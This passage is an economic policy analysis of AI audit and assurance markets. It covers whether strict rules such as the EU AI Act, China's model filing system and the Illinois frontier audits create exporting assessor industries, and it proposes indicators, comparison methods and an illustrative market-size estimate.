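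Access to the systems affects where the work takes place. An auditor working under New York's rules needs only a data file and can be anywhere. Carbon verifiers had to visit projects, and much of the trade moved to the countries where the projects were. Frontier evaluation may likewise move to California if evaluators have to work inside developers' offices, although the firms could still be foreign-owned, like the German solar laboratories in China. Without access, an audit may be impossible. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, an Indian state's system for matching people's records, but was denied access and could publish only its method and its human rights findings.

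### Honest assessors and late standards

Protection from client pressure was not necessary for exports. Carbon verifiers sold their services around the world while being chosen and paid by the developers they judged. The Gujarat experiment gave auditors that protection and made their reports far more truthful, but it did not involve exports. Protection matters most when nobody else would notice a false report. Buyers of solar panels cared whether the panels lasted, so a German laboratory could lose its reputation by approving bad ones, even though manufacturers were its customers. Buyers of AI audits may care less about accuracy, especially if they only need a document for a regulator.

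Standards and trained staff should both exist before a deadline, and the AI Act shows the problems that arise when they don't. Of the two, staff appear to matter more. Denmark had no turbine standards when approvals began, but its test station had staff, some rough calculations and permission to learn on the job. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) also wrote many of its rules as it went along, and had to correct them repeatedly. Privacy software firms did not wait for official certification either.

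Meyers and de Streel warn that postponing the AI Act's deadlines could encourage companies to work slowly on future standards, since industry helps write them and late standards now look like a way to delay a law. They want transition periods that are demanding but achievable. Illinois has given its auditors about a year and a half, which may be enough for the few audits it needs.

### Rules that no other country shares

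An idiosyncratic rule creates demand in only one country, so firms may become very good at meeting it and still have nothing to sell abroad. In the cases where Beise-Zee and Rennings found that strict regulation had created lead markets, by contrast, the rules were part of a worldwide trend. Most rules are only partly idiosyncratic. For example, firms can't use New York's racial categories abroad, but they can still use their skill in collecting hiring data and comparing groups.

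China is a good test because it has the strong home demand that New York lacked. Companies must get approval before they offer most generative AI services to the public. Under Guangzhou's official filing guide, the company assesses its own model and submits the results, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions, and test accounts with and without its extra content filters. The provincial internet regulator reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the national regulator reviews it again and issues a filing number. If it fails, the company adjusts it and tries again. Services that only use an approved model go through a simpler registration.

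The Cyberspace Administration of China (2026), the national regulator, announced in November that 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 had registered by the end of October. About 190 models had filed by August 2024. Pi and colleagues regard the system as a form of pre-sale approval. Companies that skip it risk fines and forced removal, and some app stores have already removed noncompliant services.

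In China, the state is the main buyer of outside testing. A Shanghai procurement document covers at least 28 safety assessments of online services, including generative AI, to support the city's internet regulator. The contractor must provide a team of at least ten, with two working on site. A tender from Shanghai's Xuhui district, worth up to 1.25 million yuan (about $175,000), covers at least 60 advice sessions to help local companies file or register, plus 15 safety tests of their algorithms. One authority is therefore paying to help companies pass a test that another runs. Bidders score extra points for experience with Chinese filings. Neither contract involves a foreign customer.

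Chinese companies may hire assessors too. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the technical document that guided filings from 2024, let providers assess themselves or have a third party do it. In Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based on interviews in 2024, some Chinese lawyers said the regulator also outsourced official tests to third-party agencies. Bit Wise could not identify the agencies.

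Much of this expertise concerns political control. The lawyers agreed that the official tests focused on content. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard in force since November 2025, lists 31 types of risk and requires at least 90 percent of a service's sampled output to be free of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the 2024 draft and noted that it aimed mainly at content the Communist Party finds objectionable, such as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Few foreign regulators would pay for tests that look for such criticism.

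But CSET's other examples included hate speech, defamation and copyright infringement, which also worry governments elsewhere. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the Chinese state is also building a benchmark that covers data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact). Chinese testers could sell tests for these shared concerns abroad if foreign buyers trusted them, and governments that want similar control over political speech might buy the political tests.

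Foreign developers that serve the Chinese public must also file, so they could become export customers, but few foreign chatbots operate in China. Bit Wise suggests that the rule may also lead companies to launch products overseas while they wait for approval at home.

### What importing countries gain and lose

A foreign auditor may be the only outsider who ever examines a system in a poorer country. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how their organisation, Eticas, audited Robot Laura, software that predicts which hospital patients in Brazil are getting worse. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were correct for 68 percent of flagged men but only 39 percent of flagged women. The data came from a single hospital, but the finding gave staff a specific reason to be careful.

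The benefit depends on who sees the report. Eticas also audited a Latin American government's model that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. The model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. As a result, the public in the importing country did not learn the findings, and Eticas could not use the audit to win other clients.

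Imported tests can also mislead. Three academic audits in India found that commercial face and speech recognition services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse with Indian faces and voices. If an importing country accepts certificates based on foreign test data, it may approve systems that work poorly for its own people. It may also come to depend on foreign gatekeepers. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the bodies accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, are almost all in richer countries.

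Exporters and importers have different interests. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the countries where AI systems operate should have their own evaluators, but an exporting firm benefits when its customers keep coming back. Eticas and the German development agency GIZ have published their assessment method, which makes later assessments cheaper and leaves less to charge for. Denmark similarly helped India build a turbine test station.

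Importing governments have some bargaining power because they decide whose audit reports to accept. They could insist on publication before an audit begins, tests in local languages and a local partner. Galdon Clavell and Magaard would start with the development banks and foundations that fund much of the AI in poorer countries, and want them to pay for independent evaluation as a condition of every grant. They put dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year. Spending 5 percent of that on evaluation would provide $17.5 million to $30 million a year for local and foreign auditors together.

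## Indicators that would show success or displacement

Official statistics can't yet show whether a strict AI rule has created exporters. Statistics offices sort companies by industry code, and the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study Methodological Annex* explains that AI has no formal code, so researchers use experimental methods to find AI companies in other industries. AI assurance companies are even harder to find. A specialist tester may appear under technical testing, along with firms that inspect lifts, while a consultancy that audits algorithms appears under business services. Trade figures use similarly broad categories.

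Commissioned studies fill part of the gap, but their results depend on what the researchers decide to count. Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* also had to use an experimental method for a neighbouring market. DSIT's 2024 study of British AI assurance could only narrow London's share of suppliers to between 47 and 69 percent, and it estimated the difference between the market's turnover and possible demand at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a forecast that the world market will grow from $1.63 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, which means more than doubling every year on average.

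Researchers could repeat the British study with the same definitions and also ask each supplier how much of its assurance revenue comes from customers abroad and where its parent company is based. This would be quicker than creating a new industry code, which would take years to agree. Other governments could copy the survey.

### Measuring exports

Export intensity is the simplest measure of success:

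export intensity = assurance revenue from foreign customers ÷ total assurance revenue

Both figures should exclude a firm's other business, because a large consultancy's foreign tax work would otherwise outweigh its AI audits. Export intensity can rise even when exports don't, for example if a government postpones its law and home sales collapse, so success also requires the value of exports to rise.

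Revealed comparative advantage (RCA) compares a country with the rest of the world:

RCA = assurance share of the country's services exports ÷ assurance share of the world's services exports

A revealed comparative advantage (RCA) above 1 means that a country specialises in assurance. Like the specialisation figures for environmental goods, RCA depends on the country's other exports, and nobody can calculate it properly until enough countries count assurance in the same way.

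Certificates could provide evidence sooner, through the share that a country's certifiers issue to clients abroad. A useful register would list the certifier, its parent company and the client's country. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is a good place to start, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that it covers an organisation's procedures and documents, not how its AI behaves. Early certifiers may also win foreign clients only because those countries have no certifiers yet. India's accreditation body, for example, has just begun to adapt its framework for this standard. If European certifiers still have Indian clients five years after local rivals appear, that will be stronger evidence of success than having them now.

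The share of a country's assessment reports that foreign authorities accept without repeating the work is a better indicator than the number of recognition agreements, which is easy to count but can include agreements nobody uses. This acceptance rate measures access to a market, so it should rise before sales do.

For frontier models, the best public source is the report that a developer publishes with each model, often called a system card. Researchers can record the home country of every outside evaluator it names, but these records have large gaps. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards, including many of Google DeepMind's, refer to outside evaluators without naming them. A count would therefore overrepresent evaluators that work for more open companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers also decide when to use outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026)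 quotes Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies, which promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which promises it "when available and feasible".

Records of third-party evaluation should improve. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a standard page for each model that shows how many results the developer and third parties have reported on each topic. Adding the evaluator's country would be easy, but the count would also have to separate paid work from tests that outsiders run on public models without a contract. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois will require developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including how far any third-party evaluators were involved.

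Official expert panels are a poor guide to which countries are competitive, because nationality quotas can shape their membership. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026 to advise on general-purpose models. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that at least 80 percent must come from the EU or its close trading partners in EFTA and the EEA, with no more than three from any one country.

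### Measuring quality

An export figure can't show whether the audits are any good, as the carbon verifiers demonstrated. The most direct test is to repeat some of the work:

back-check error rate = passes that a second assessor finds to be false ÷ all results the second assessor repeats

In Gujarat the rate of false passes was 29 percent under the old payment system. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for frontier AI, in which a separate auditor with the same access repeats the audit. The second auditor would need the same version of the model, because developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy. The second auditor should also count false failures, because careless auditors make mistakes in both directions, while auditors under pressure from clients mostly make mistakes that suit the client.

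The share of adverse findings is easier to collect but harder to interpret. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, offers a precedent because it requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 84 percent of the first year's audits and 83 percent of the second year's reached a negative overall opinion. But only 11 percent of opinions on individual duties were negative in the first year, and 6 percent in the second. These figures are consistent because a platform can meet nearly all its duties and still fail overall.

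The fall from 11 to 6 percent may mean that the platforms improved, as KPMG concludes, or that the auditors became more lenient. KPMG is itself an audit firm, so it might be expected to prefer the first explanation. Auditors also treated similar facts differently. X received no negative opinion on any single duty but failed overall because of the European Commission's open investigations, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram responded to such investigations by giving no overall opinion. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share, perhaps partly because its auditor judged whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each judgement to every duty in the article.

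DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that the audits had unjustified gaps and that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or assess systemic risks properly. A low share of adverse findings could come from good platforms or timid auditors, so it means little without back-checks. A share close to zero is still a warning sign, as in Gujarat, where 93 percent of plants passed audits for soot and dust.

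### Measuring displacement

Displacement can affect the regulated companies or their assessors, and one measure can't cover both. For assessors, the main sign is the share of the home market that foreign suppliers hold:

foreign share = foreign suppliers' assurance sales in the country ÷ all assurance sales in the country

For developers, the most useful measure is launch delay, the number of days between a product's first release anywhere and its release in the regulated country. Researchers should report the median delay and separately count the products that never arrive, since omitting them would hide the worst cases. Companies stagger launches for many reasons, so the delay should be compared with the delay in a country without similar rules. If a model reaches Australia 35 days after the United States and the EU 40 days after, the AI Act probably explains only about five days of the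 EU delay.

Launches are a better indicator than the location of a developer's headquarters, because the AI Act also covers foreign developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a similar reach in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Investment share is a region's share of the money that investors put into young AI companies. Its level is weak evidence about the effects of regulation. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) reports that in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied and five before the Commission proposed the AI Act, venture capitalists invested about €6.5 billion in the EU and €39.4 billion in the United States. Only a change in Europe's share after a rule could be evidence against it, and researchers should check whether one or two very large deals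 caused the change.

Staff location data should cover assessors and developers separately. They catch cases that export figures miss, where a company does well abroad by moving its jobs there, as German solar testers partly did when they opened laboratories in China. Firm exits should be recorded with their reasons, because closing, moving abroad and being bought by a foreign company affect a country differently. Exits should also be compared with the number of new firms, since ten exits matter much less in a year with thirty new companies than in a year with none.

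### Building the comparison

Any of these numbers could change without a new law, so researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the rule. The difference-in-differences method that economists used to study venture capital after the GDPR would also work here, preferably with the average of several similar countries as the comparison instead of the United States alone.

Researchers should choose the comparison countries before they see the results. Good candidates resemble the regulated country in their amount of AI use and their professional services, and their assurance sales grew at about the same rate for several years before the rule. Researchers can then check whether the result could be due to chance, as Tomić and Dragičević did, by repeating the calculation as if each comparison country had passed the rule.

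The most common mistake is to credit a policy with a change that had already begun. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) followed 1,104 websites registered outside the EU for 83 weeks and compared each site's EU visitors with its other visitors. After the French regulator fined Google in January 2019, traffic from the EU fell by a further 5.1 percent relative to traffic from elsewhere. But the GDPR's effect was already growing before the fine, so the fall might have happened without the fine.

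Overlapping rules also make growth hard to attribute. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the EU's code of practice already asks signatories to use external evaluators, and the Illinois audits begin less than three years after the code appeared. An evaluator that grows in 2028 could have gained its new clients because of either. The rules can affect comparison countries too. British firms sell help with the AI Act, for example, so comparing the EU with Britain would understate the Act's effect. Companies may also hire assessors before a law applies, which would inflate the baseline.

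Comparing two products covered by the AI Act would avoid some of these problems. From December 2027 the Act's duties will cover both hiring software, which the maker assesses, and biometric systems, which may need assessment by a notified body. Companies selling either product will face the same economy and the same regulators. If sales of outside assessments grow faster for biometrics than for hiring software, and by a much wider margin than outside the EU, the most likely cause is the requirement for an outside assessor. The numbers will be small, though, and the difference will shrink once harmonised standards let biometric companies assess themselves.

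### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Country A passes a strict audit law, and Country B, a similar country, does not. The table shows figures for each country at two points four years apart, in millions of dollars.

| Measure | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic firms' assurance revenue | 100 | 260 | 100 | 140 |
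| Exports included in that revenue | 30 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Export intensity | 30% | 12% | 30% | 26% |
| Foreign suppliers' sales in the country | 30 | 120 | 30 | 42 |
| Foreign share of the home market | 30% | 34% | 30% | 29% |
| RCA | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The RCA figures are based on assumed growth in services exports from $10 billion to $12 billion for each country and from $500 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and in world assurance exports from $1 billion to $2 billion. In millions of dollars, Country A's RCA after the law is (30 ÷ 12,000) ÷ (2,000 ÷ 600,000) = 0.75.

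Country A's assurance industry grew by 160 percent, but its exports did not grow. Subtracting Country B's growth suggests that the law added $120 million to domestic firms' revenue (160 − 40) and reduced exports by $6 million (0 − 6). Country A used to sell as much assurance abroad as it bought, and it now buys $90 million more than it sells.

Country A's auditors may have been too busy at home to look for foreign clients. In that case, exports might recover once firms had trained more staff, and a single review after four years would be too early to call the policy a failure. Alternatively, the audits may have followed rules that no other country shared, in which case exports would stay flat.

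### How big the Illinois audit market could be

A simple formula gives the likely value of the audits that Illinois will require from 2028:

market size = number of covered developers × average audit fee

AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* describes a cost estimate for privacy risk assessments, made by multiplying the cost per business by three different numbers of businesses. The totals were $89 million, $177 million and $354 million.

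The developers are hard to count because their number is changing quickly. In 2025 *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to California's frontier law, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have trained a model above the computing threshold that Illinois now uses. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies fall under California's law, whose thresholds match those of Illinois. It also states that no current model meets the computing threshold. That is wrong, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed it in February 2025. The estimate of five to eight companies is still plausible.

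Forecasts of the number of models are much higher. Epoch AI expects around 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median of 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 45 to 148. But the Illinois audit covers a developer, which may release several such models a year, so more models would make each audit bigger without adding clients.

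The low and middle cases base fees on Brundage and colleagues' rough costs for limited and moderate audits. The high case bases them on nearly continuous access, and it also allows for new developers and for foreign developers that serve users in Illinois.

| Case | Covered developers | Fee per audit | Market per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| Middle | 8 | $1 million | $8 million |
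| High | 15 | $5 million | $75 million |

The middle case would support about 32 jobs if each employee brought in $250,000. Even the high case is less than a twentieth of what AVL, the Austrian engine-testing company, earned in 2025. If all 15 developers paid $25 million a year, as Enron once paid its financial auditor, the market would be worth $375 million, but Enron was one of America's largest companies.

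Technical work could push fees up. TNW reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days to have an AI model read more than 70,000 messages that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the credits free. Most Illinois audits should need far less computing, since they check whether a developer met its legal duties. Fees could fall after the first year. Under the privacy estimate's assumptions, later years cost only 15 to 30 percent as much as the first. An independent auditor would probably save less, because it has to gather new evidence each time.

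Little of this money would be export revenue. If two of the eight developers in the middle case were foreign and hired American auditors, the United States would earn $2 million a year from abroad. If a British firm won two of the American clients, they would pay the same amount to Britain. Real figures should replace these guesses fairly soon. Large frontier developers must register with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027, which will give officials an exact count. The published audit reports should show which auditors they hired, unless the developers redact the names.

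### Dates and results that would count against each side

The end of 2026 is the best baseline still available because it falls just before Illinois starts registering developers and almost a year before the EU's main high-risk duties begin. The AI Act has been in force since 2024 and some assessors have already hired for it, so the baseline survey should also collect firms' revenue back to 2023.

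A first review could happen in mid-2029, when the first Illinois reports should be public and the EU's duties for listed uses will have applied for about eighteen months. That is long enough to count audits and launch delays but too short to judge exports. The main review should wait until the end of 2032, five years after the duties begin. A single early review would have missed the carbon verifiers' retreat. If the EU postpones its duties again, the reviews should move back by the same amount.

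Both sides should agree in advance on what evidence would prove them wrong. The thresholds below are proposals, and every change is relative to the comparison countries.

| Measure at the end of 2032 | Counts against the claim that strict rules create exporters | Counts against the claim that strict rules drive business away |
|---|---|---|
| Export intensity | No increase | An increase of 10 percentage points or more, with rising export value |
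| RCA in assurance | Below 1, or falling | Above 1 and rising |
| Foreign share of the home market | An increase of 10 percentage points or more | No increase |
| Launch delay | Does not test this claim | Less than 30 days longer, with no more products withheld |
| Developers' staff and investment share | Does not test this claim | No decline |
| Back-check error rate | Above 20 percent, even if exports grow | Does not test this claim |

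Supporters usually argue that strict rules produce skills that foreigners want to buy. The last row is relevant because a high error rate would mean that foreigners were buying something other than those skills. Supporters might still object that an auditor can sell bad audits abroad for years.

Both claims could also be wrong. Domestic assessors might grow quickly but sell almost nothing abroad, while developers stayed and launched their products on time. The result would be a domestic compliance industry, and the government would have to justify its law by the harm it prevented. If rules change in the comparison countries, or if fewer than about five countries collect the figures, it may be impossible to tell in 2032 whether either claim was right.
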